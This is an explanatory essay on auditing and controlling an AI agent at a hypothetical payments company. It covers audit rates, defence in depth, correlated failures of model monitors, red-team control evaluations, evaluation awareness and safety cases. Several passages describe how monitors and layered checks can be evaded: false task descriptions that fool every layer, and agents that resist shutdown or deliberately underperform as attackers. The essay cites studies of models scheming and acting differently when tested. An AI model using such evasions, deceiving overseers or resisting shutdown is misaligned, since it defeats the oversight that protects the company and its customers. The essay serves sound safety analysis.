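The best-known test of whether audits deter corruption is *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money, typically about $8,800. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told, before construction began, that their project would certainly be audited.

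To measure theft, Olken had engineers dig samples out of each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some material always blows away or gets lost, he also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

On average, 24% of the spending was missing. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so most of the reduction must have come from officials expecting an audit rather than from auditors recovering money.

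But almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. If audits always exposed theft and led to punishment, that certainty should have stopped it. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved a crime, and prosecutions were rare. Officials mainly risked having the findings read out at a village meeting, returning money in public, and losing future projects. The audits also led officials to give more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests some replaced one kind of corruption with another.

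### What a model has to lose

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) divides the parties to a treaty into compliers, who keep the rules anyway; violators, who break them regardless; and "deterrables", who keep them only if they might get caught. Some of the Indonesian officials were evidently deterrable. The payments company doesn't know which type its model is, and the audit rate will change the model's behaviour only if it is deterrable.

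Most of what deterred the officials has no obvious counterpart for a model, which has no neighbours to face and no savings from which to repay money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that fines and lost licences are hard to apply to AI agents, partly because agents don't necessarily share human interests. Developers could try to build in such interests, but an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its employer. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that most current systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and that a system with a strong drive to preserve itself might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

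Correction, meaning further training to change a model's behavior, is a more promising substitute for punishment because it can work on a model that has no fear of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to training. In the paper, a model's "incentive" to do something means only that training makes the model more likely to do it. One model answers questions and another decides which answers to audit. Suppose training gives the first model an extra reward of Ω for a bad answer, and passing an audit earns R more than failing one. The audit rate that cancels the advantage of a bad answer is then Ω/R. This is the same formula as before, with Ω as the gain and R as the gain plus the loss.

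Agarwal and colleagues also found it hard to keep up the audit rate, an old problem for inspectors. Heavier penalties make the answering model behave better, which leaves the auditing model with less to gain from auditing. The researchers therefore kept adjusting both models' rewards during training. On programming tasks, this reduced confident wrong answers by up to 52%. However, they used a fairly small model and were trying to reduce false answers, not sabotage. Training also needs many repetitions, so it would do little to prevent a harmful act that a model attempts only once, after training has ended. *Deviant Machines* (2026) warns that penalties may also teach evasion.

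Withdrawal, or shutting the model down, could deter a model that pursues goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the usual argument that an agent can achieve almost none of its goals after being switched off, so shutdown is a loss for it even if it doesn't value its own existence. That loss also gives the agent a reason to disable the switch. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model that, for almost all goals, a misaligned agent's best strategy is to avoid or prevent shutdown.

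*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more optimistic about sanctions. It imagines a misaligned superintelligence that wants zinc and can either buy it or steal it. If people would punish theft, the system does better by buying, so it obeys the law despite being misaligned. The argument assumes that the system cannot escape punishment, which is doubtful for a very capable one. It also assumes that people lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. The payments company would probably not give up an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day over one bad refund, so a threat to do so would not be credible.

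Withdrawal also takes away only an agent's later opportunities. An agent stealing $49 at a time would lose many future thefts. But if a single act would achieve everything the agent wanted, it would lose nothing by being shut down afterwards, and s would be close to zero for the act that worries the company most.

Experiments with current models give little reason to assume that they respond to punishment as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated an experiment in which players contribute to a common fund and can punish each other. Punishment helped to sustain contributions among people, but slightly reduced them among AI agents. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose how honestly to report the factors behind an answer. They almost always chose the most profitable option when the researchers listed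 the expected payoffs, but did so much less reliably when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit policy. A more capable model might work them out, but an audit policy cannot deter a model that doesn't draw the intended conclusion from it.

### What audits find without deterring anyone

Audits can be useful even if they deter nobody, because they may still find violations. Suppose that the company audits 5% of actions at random and that an audit finds 80% of violations. Each violation then has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of discovery and goes unnoticed 96% of the time. The chance that n independent violations all go unnoticed is 0.96ⁿ, which falls to about half when n is 17. At the company's actual audit rate of 1%, detection takes much longer:

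| Number of violations | Chance all escape at a 5% audit rate | Chance all escape at a 1% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 17 | 50% | 87% |
| 100 | 2% | 45% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | 2% |

This works quite well against the scheme to send 2,000 refunds of $49 to the wrong accounts. Even at a 1% audit rate, the company would have an even chance of noticing by the 87th refund, after losing about $4,300 of the $98,000. It could then stop the agent and try to recover the money.

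Catching a model in a violation is also more informative than catching a village official. One official's theft reveals little about the official in the next village, but the same model does all 10,000 of the company's tasks. One confirmed violation is therefore a reason to re-examine all the model's work and to stop the model everywhere at once.

However, the calculation assumes that reviewers have a fresh 80% chance of recognising each violation they open. They might instead always recognise 80% of the types of violation and never recognise the other 20%. At the 5% audit rate, the chance that 17 violations of one type all escape would then be only slightly higher, at about 53%. But it would stay above 20% however long the scheme ran, because there would be a 20% chance that the violations were of a type the reviewers never recognise.

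### Checking before or after the agent acts

Random audits give almost no protection against a single irreversible act. If the agent sends the company's customer records to a stranger, the next day's audit has less than a 1% chance of finding this, and even if it does, nobody can undo the leak. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay before detection the "critical time". For a wrong refund, this might be the several days before the recipient withdraws the money. For leaked records it is zero, so a check has to happen before the records are sent.

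Moving the same random checks earlier would help very little, because a 1% sample would still let about 99% of such acts through. The company has to focus its checks on the tasks that could do irreversible harm. Suppose 60 of the 10,000 daily tasks need permission to export customer records, delete backups or change the rules for paying merchants. Reviewers could check all 60 before they run and use their other 40 checks on a random sample of the rest.

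If reviewers recognise 80% of harmful actions, the chance that an irreversible one gets through falls from about 99% to 20%. However, these 60 tasks have to wait for a person, and small frauds last longer. The company would now need about 215 refunds, and roughly $10,500 in losses, to have an even chance of noticing the refund scheme. That is probably a good trade, since the company can survive that loss but may not survive a leak of every customer's records.

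A 20% chance of failure is still high when the failure would be a disaster, and the true figure could be much higher if the agent chose a kind of harm that reviewers usually miss. If the agent seldom needs to export records, the company might do better to withdraw that permission.

The agent's description of a task should not determine whether a person checks it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* shows that models overwhelmingly left things out when the chance of an audit depended on what they reported and the payoffs were explicit, but overwhelmingly told the truth when audits ignored the report. In a separate simulation, a 10% minimum of audits that ignored the report made truthful reporting the best choice in 98.4% of cases. The payments company can avoid relying on the agent's description by sorting tasks according to the permissions they use, which its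 software enforces.

### Where to spend the remaining checks

If the company checked only its riskiest tasks, an agent that knew this would do its damage in other tasks. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using Stackelberg security games to address this. In these games, a defender commits to a randomised schedule and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols.

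Suppose the company has 100 checks for two kinds of task, with 100 of each kind a day. A harmful task of type A would cost $10,000 and one of type B $5,000, and for simplicity reviewers catch everything they check. An attacker who knows the schedule will pick the type with the higher expected damage:

| Checks on A | Checks on B | Expected damage from attacking A | Expected damage from attacking B |
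|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 50 | 50 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 67 | 33 | $3,300 | $3,350 |

The last schedule, which gives type A twice as many checks as type B, is the best because it leaves the attacker almost nothing to gain by switching targets. Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control, where inspectors have to work hardest wherever a violation would benefit the violator most.

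Kim and colleagues recommend judging a task's stakes by its worst plausible outcomes rather than its average error, so that medical tasks, which may fail rarely but disastrously, get more attention than coding tasks that fail often but with little harm. Their paper is a research proposal without experiments, and they say that estimating the stakes is one of the main difficulties. The attackers they consider are mostly people, such as paid annotators who corrupt training data, but the same calculation applies when the attacker is a model.

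The company must also decide how thorough each check should be. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers an inspector who divides her effort between two parties. She should spread her time over both if she finds less with each extra hour, but pick one at random and spend all her time there if she finds more. Software review may be closer to the second case when a reviewer has to understand an update before she can find anything wrong with it. If the team cut each check from twenty minutes to two, they could open a thousand tasks a day but might not understand any of them.

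A trusted monitor could make better use of the budget by choosing which tasks people review. If the hundred tasks it ranked most suspicious each day included 30% of the harmful ones, reviewers who checked that hundred would see 30% of harmful tasks instead of 1%. But they would never see a harmful task that the monitor consistently rated as safe, so the company might reserve 20 of the hundred checks for a random sample. Each task the monitor missed would then have about a 0.2% chance of review. The random checks would eventually expose a repeated fraud, but they would hardly ever stop a single act that the monitor had missed.

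## When several safeguards fail together

Another safeguard may still stop a harmful act that gets past the monitor. Supporters of defence in depth, the practice of placing several safeguards one behind another, accept that every safeguard has holes, but they expect an attacker to find it far harder to get through all of them than through one.

Suppose the payments company puts every risky software update through an automatic test, a monitor that can block it, and a human reviewer. Each layer misses 10% of harmful updates. If the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the others, all three miss a harmful update with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

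The layers may also fail together for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. All three might rely on the agent's own description of what the update is for. A false description could lead someone to write the wrong test, give the monitor the wrong thing to compare the code with, and mislead the reviewer. Suppose this accounts for one tenth of each layer's misses. Then 1% of harmful updates get past all three layers at once. Among the other 99%, each layer independently misses 9 in 99, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. The joint miss rate is:

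0.01 + 0.99 × (9/99)³ ≈ 0.0107

This is about 1.1%, roughly ten times the rate for independent layers. Someone who tested each layer separately would find a 10% miss rate in both cases and wouldn't see the difference.

| Number of layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Because of the shared cause, adding layers cannot bring the rate below 1%. A fourth layer would hardly change it, but halving the probability of the shared cause would lower the rate for the original three layers to about 0.6%.

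A model that noticed how much the company relied on its descriptions could write a false one every time, and all three layers might then miss every harmful update.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed protecting critical systems by having several teams each write their own program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This should make the system much more reliable if the programs fail independently.

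*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already come through several million tests.

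Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of them too.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, but comparing cosines can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They do not think the specification was to blame.

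The programs were short and written by students, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

The same data also give some support to redundancy. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, on average. I calculate from the published counts that two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. Adding a second program made an undetected failure at least 50 times less likely, although the reduction would have been nearly 2,000 times if the programs had failed independently. To get this benefit, the operator needs something safe to do when the programs disagree. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg,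 and the signals turned red if the results differed. The payments company could similarly hold a transfer when two checks disagree.

The more reliable a system is, the harder it is to measure how often its safeguards fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when failures must be extremely rare. Confirming a joint failure rate of one in a billion would take billions of tests.

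### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with N-version programming again. A company could also ask several models whether a task looks suspicious. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

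Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a way to measure this. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so simple agreement exaggerates their similarity. A simplified version of the measure is:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

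Unrelated mistakes give a score of 0, and the score approaches 1 as the overlap grows. If the two models in the example agreed on 91% of questions, they would score 0.5. The full version of the score also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

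In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On four-option questions given to 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

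Random picking is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a rough comparison with people. Across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts helps as much as averaging this many independent ones:

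n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 2.1.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but models that were wrong often outvoted those that were right.

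All these studies measured ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers, and many of the models are now old. None measured how often two models overlook the same sabotage, but the results still make it unwise to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

### A monitor with the same blind spots

The payments company's trusted monitor, usually a weaker model than the agent it checks, can read all 10,000 of the day's tasks, while the five human reviewers can open only a hundred. But when the monitor chooses which tasks the reviewers see, the two don't work as separate layers. Suppose the monitor sends reviewers 80% of harmful tasks and the reviewers recognise 80% of those. Together they catch 64%, and 36% escape. If the monitor and the reviewers each examined every task, failed independently, and could each stop a task without the other, only 4% would escape.

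Kim, Garg and colleagues also had one model mark another's answers without an answer key. The judge accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself and rejected right answers that it couldn't find. As a result, judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were and underrated models that were more accurate. A weak monitor checking a strong agent may therefore reject so much good work that it uses up the reviewers' hundred checks, and still pass the errors that both models make.

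Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in all nine judges they tested. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The study shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing how capable it is.

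Buying the monitor from another developer would help a little. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed two sets of exam questions and found that pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, by about 2 percentage points on one set and 7 on the other, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Models from different companies still showed most of the agreement.

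The company would probably gain more from a different kind of safeguard. For example, payment software could refuse to send more than $2,000 in refunds a day without a second signature. The cap doesn't require anyone to understand the agent's code or believe its explanations, so a clever description won't get past it. Someone may set the cap too high, and it doesn't protect customer records. But these weaknesses have little to do with what a language model overlooks, so the cap and the monitor are less likely to fail on the same theft.

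If the company uses several monitors, a majority vote is a poor way to combine them, because a harmful task that only one monitor notices will go ahead. The company could instead send people any task that at least one monitor flags, but this would raise more false alarms. Three monitors that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless tasks would together flag up to 6%, or about 600 a day, but the team can check only a hundred.

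### Guards who think someone else is watching

Adding people creates new problems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Each new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards may also try less hard when they expect colleagues to step in, which Sagan called social shirking. And an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

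*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates these ideas on a computer. When the number of guards grew faster than managers' ability to supervise them, the number of infiltrators rose, and security improved for a while and then fell. Shirking reduced the benefit of having more guards and made the infiltration problem worse, but overcompensation did not cause a decline on its own. The simulation assumes Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show that his mechanisms could cause a decline but not how strong they are in real guard forces.

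Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much depends on their strength. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn also considers what happens if each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15%, or by 5%, of its current level. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, the chance that somebody stops it is:

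| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn knew of no public data showing which column is closest to the truth. He added that guards can be more effective in a larger force, because there are enough of them to require two for every critical task and because they may be more willing to fight if they expect to win.

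*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a collection of real failures, describes the case of Nidal Hasan, a US Army major who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Counter-terrorism teams in San Diego and Washington both knew that he had been emailing a suspected terrorist. Each thought the other was monitoring his messages, and neither was. The payments company could make the same mistake if five reviewers shared a queue of alarms and nobody was responsible for any particular alarm.

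In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been raising ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall and assumed it was construction work. The plant had many layers of security, but most could only raise an alarm, and all of them depended on guards who had stopped responding.

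Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because they went wrong, so the cases can't show how often extra guards help. Bunn and Sagan still recommend defence in depth, as long as it is genuine. At one Russian nuclear institute, staff leaving a vault had to pass through an American radiation detector and then a less sensitive Russian one. Every Thursday, work in the building next door set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off. Everyone who worked there knew this, so any of them planning a theft would have known to do it on a Thursday.

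Requiring two people to approve an action can fail in a similar way. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, two managers had to act together to open the vault. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and left with £26 million. Two reviewers at the payments company could both approve a harmful action if they relied on the same false summary from the agent. The company could have one of them work only from the code and the payment records.

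## What a test by attackers can prove

The payments company can find out whether two reviewers really check independently by having someone try to fool both of them. A control evaluation does the same for all the safeguards together. Suppose a red team spends a month trying to get harmful changes past the company's tests, monitor and reviewers, and never succeeds. The company would like to conclude that the model wouldn't succeed either:

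1. The red team tried as hard as it could to cause harm, under the conditions of real use.
2. It failed.
3. The model is no better at this than the red team.
4. So the safeguards will hold against the model.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only probable, because a model exactly as skilled as the red team might think of something the red team happened to overlook.

The premises are also hard to check. A red team may give up early, especially if its members built the safeguards and want them to pass. Reviewers who know that a red team is active will probably read more carefully. A test run on a copy of the company's systems may lack a permission that someone recently gave the real agent.

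A test can show that the red team failed only if the scorers can recognise a successful attack. Scorers who look only for missing money might record an attack as a failure even though it sent customer records to a stranger. Human attackers can point out what the scorers missed, but an untrusted model playing the attacker might not.

### Three hundred failed attacks

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. If attempts succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the same limit, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

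A 1% chance of success per attempt is not very reassuring if the model can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To show by testing alone that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is at most about 1%, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

The model can keep trying only if nobody notices its failures. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, that the company catches it with probability c, and that otherwise nothing happens and the model tries again. The chance that the model succeeds before the company catches it is:

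s / (s + c)

If s is 1%, this is about 2% when c is 50% and about 17% when c is 5%. The testers should therefore record how many of the 300 failed attempts raised an alarm.

All these figures assume that the model's attempts resemble the trials, as if someone had drawn both at random from the same pool. But an adversary chooses its cases, so the meaning of 300 failures depends on what the red team tried:

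| The 300 failed trials | What they support, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Independent draws from the attacks the model would use | Under 1% of attacks succeed |
| Thirty on each of ten kinds of software update | Under 10% succeed against the weakest kind |
| Ten strategies, each repeated 30 times with the same result | Under 26% of such strategies work |
| None on a particular kind of update | Nothing about that kind |

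The second row applies to a model that knows where the safeguards are weakest and attacks only there. The company has only thirty failures as evidence about any one kind of update, so the limit is ten times looser. The third row applies if repeating a strategy always gives the same result. The repeats then add no evidence, so the red team has in effect run only ten trials.

Good red teams study the safeguards, try an attack, and change the plan when it fails, so their attacks aren't a random sample. Three hundred failures by a team that keeps learning are stronger evidence than 300 failures of random attacks, but we can't use the rule of three to calculate how much stronger.

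Real use also produces cases that testers didn't anticipate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring. Running the original tests more times might have set a tighter limit on how often the failures they measured occur, without revealing the ones staff found.

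### Why security claims are hard to test

Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. One successful attack refutes the claim that a set of safeguards is enough. If no attack has succeeded, the system may be secure, or nobody may have found the flaw yet. A claim of security also covers all future attacks, so no number of failed attacks can prove it.

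Herley mainly criticizes a different kind of claim, that some measure is necessary for security. To refute the claim that every secure password has at least 12 characters, someone would have to produce a secure password with fewer. But nobody can observe that a password is secure, only that no one has broken it so far. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but an advocate of longer passwords can always reply that the attack hasn't come yet.

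Security measures therefore accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. Herley gives the example of advice to use a different password for every account. Each password protects against one danger, but nobody can remember them all. For 100 accounts with random passwords of moderate strength, a person would have to remember as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

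The same problem can affect a company that treats its model as an adversary. Herley distinguishes assumptions about what an attacker cannot do from assumptions about what an attacker can do. If the payments company assumes that its model cannot read the reviewers' schedule, a successful attack using the schedule would expose the mistake. But if it assumes that the model can persuade any single reviewer, and hires more reviewers as a result, no number of years without an incident would show that the money was wasted.

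### Claims about a stated attacker

Defenders of testing can reply that they only need to establish something much narrower than security in general. The payments company could claim that four skilled engineers who have the agent's permissions and know how the safeguards work will not, in two weeks, move more than $10,000 without an alarm within the hour. The red team can try, and after two weeks everyone will know whether it succeeded.

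Herley accepts much of this reply. He recommends making an untestable claim testable by stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. Lifeboats help passengers only if the ship sinks, so comparing ships with and without them on ordinary voyages can't show whether they work. The conditions must also be definite. A claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can't be tested, because its defenders can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

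A red team can supply the attacks that ordinary use lacks, which helps the company decide which security measures to drop as well as which to add. Suppose that 40 of 200 attacks succeed when one reviewer has to approve each change, and 38 of 200 succeed when two do. The second reviewer probably adds little protection against this kind of attack, although samples of that size can't rule out a benefit of up to about 9 percentage points. Even years of records from a well-behaved model wouldn't provide this evidence, because they would contain no attacks.

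A test of a narrow claim supports only that claim. A two-week test by four engineers is a poor guide to what a model could do if it can wait for a year, and a system that meets every stated security goal can still be broken by an attack those goals don't cover. The company also can't support a broad claim by redefining it narrowly. If it defines security as resistance to its own red team, then a test in which the red team fails proves the system secure by definition, but doesn't show whether anyone will lose money.

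### Undercover at the airport

In one of the best-known tests by attackers, both the attackers and the guards were human. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried fake explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, an internal watchdog, had run the tests. One tester set off an alarm, and the officer who searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The government moved the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, to another job.

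If the 70 attempts were independent and alike, the screeners' true detection rate was between about 1% and 12%, so bad luck can't explain how many they missed. That November, the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that his staff had tested eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results. He said the testers were auditors with no special training in the work, and he blamed the failures on a mixture of technology, procedures and human error.

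The auditors' lack of training makes the result worse, because if ordinary auditors could get through, trained attackers presumably could too. If the auditors had failed 67 times out of 70, their lack of training would have made the result almost useless as reassurance about terrorists. Weak attackers can therefore show that a defence is bad much more easily than that it is good.

The figure of 67 out of 70 came from officials who had been briefed on the tests. The full results are classified, so outsiders can't tell how the testers hid the items, how many attempts they made at each airport, or whether a few methods accounted for most of the successes. Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, said such numbers never look good out of context. The tests also didn't measure how many travellers try to carry a bomb, so a 96% failure rate at the checkpoint didn't mean that a bombing was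 likely.

### When a model can recognise a test

The airport testers worked undercover because screeners who spot a test may search more carefully than usual. AI developers have the same problem, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently during the test. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it can make any test that depends on how the model chooses to behave unreliable.

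Early evidence suggested that models look better than they are when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models not to take covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other, but OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. To check, the researchers altered the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed the thought that this was a test and less common when they added it, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*.

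Newer models recognise tests more readily. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Testers must therefore keep improving their tests to learn as much from them as before.

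In a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, however, models behaved worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings more often in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

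The difference seems to have come from what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as the trick. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases with real ones only roughly, and six models is a small sample. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to rank them.

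A company can't just discount a good test result by a fixed amount, because recognising a test made models more honest in one of the two studies and was associated with ignoring warnings in the other. The researchers could also count only the suspicions that models wrote down.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a set of research priorities agreed at an international meeting in Singapore, call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. More realistic settings help only until the next model recognizes them as tests. Having someone other than the tested model carry out the attack avoids part of the problem.

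### An attacker with orders to attack

In a control evaluation, testers tell a red team to cause harm and measure how much the safeguards let through. The test doesn't depend on the model misbehaving of its own accord, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have suspected a test and behaved well. A successful attack reveals a flaw in the safeguards even if the attacker knows it is a test.

Other participants may still recognise the test. The payments company's reviewers might notice that the week's updates are odder than usual, and a trusted monitor might flag more than on an ordinary day. The company can reduce this risk by mixing the attacks into normal work without telling the reviewers when, as the airport testers did. It would have to stop any harmful updates the reviewers approved from taking effect.

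The assigned attacker must also be at least as good as the model, and this is the weakest part of the inference. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguards have a serious hole. If a strong red team that would find such a hole 80% of the time finds none, the chance falls to about 17%. If the red team is weak and would find one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%, which is hardly worth the cost of the test.

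The company can partly make up for a weaker red team by giving it advantages the model lacks, such as the monitor's source code, several months to prepare, or the chance to try again after every alarm. These advantages help most when the model would be limited by time or information. They help much less if the model can think of attacks the red team could never devise. Nobody knows how much of a gap in ability months of preparation can make up for.

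The attacker can instead be the model itself, or one just as capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the live internet from inside its training systems, cross security boundaries, or contact agents they should not be able to reach. If the models do their best, this closes the gap in ability between the attackers and the model being guarded against. Any successful attack is clear evidence of a hole in the security, whatever the model's motives.

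A failed attack is harder to interpret. An untrusted model that was working against its overseers could deliberately attack weakly and save its best idea for later. Testers can compare its performance with that of other attackers and look for an unexplained drop on tasks it usually does well. But if it is the only attacker that could find a particular hole, nobody else can tell that it held back. So when a model is much more capable than every attacker the company trusts, a test that finds no holes still leaves the company relying mostly on the assumption it was trying to avoid, that the model is not working against it.

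### From a test to a safety case

A company that wants to use test results to justify running a model has to state the other assumptions its argument depends on, which is the purpose of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

The payments company's case might begin with the claim that over the next year its agent is very unlikely to cause a loss of more than $1 million, with its present permissions and staff. A clean control evaluation would be evidence for only one part of the argument, that the red team could not get past the safeguards. The company would need separate evidence for the rest:

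- Ability tests could support the premise that the model is no better at attacking than the red team.
- A list of the attacks tried could show that the red team covered every kind of task that might lose $1 million.
- Configuration records could show that the safeguards in use are the ones the red team faced, with the same number of reviewers.

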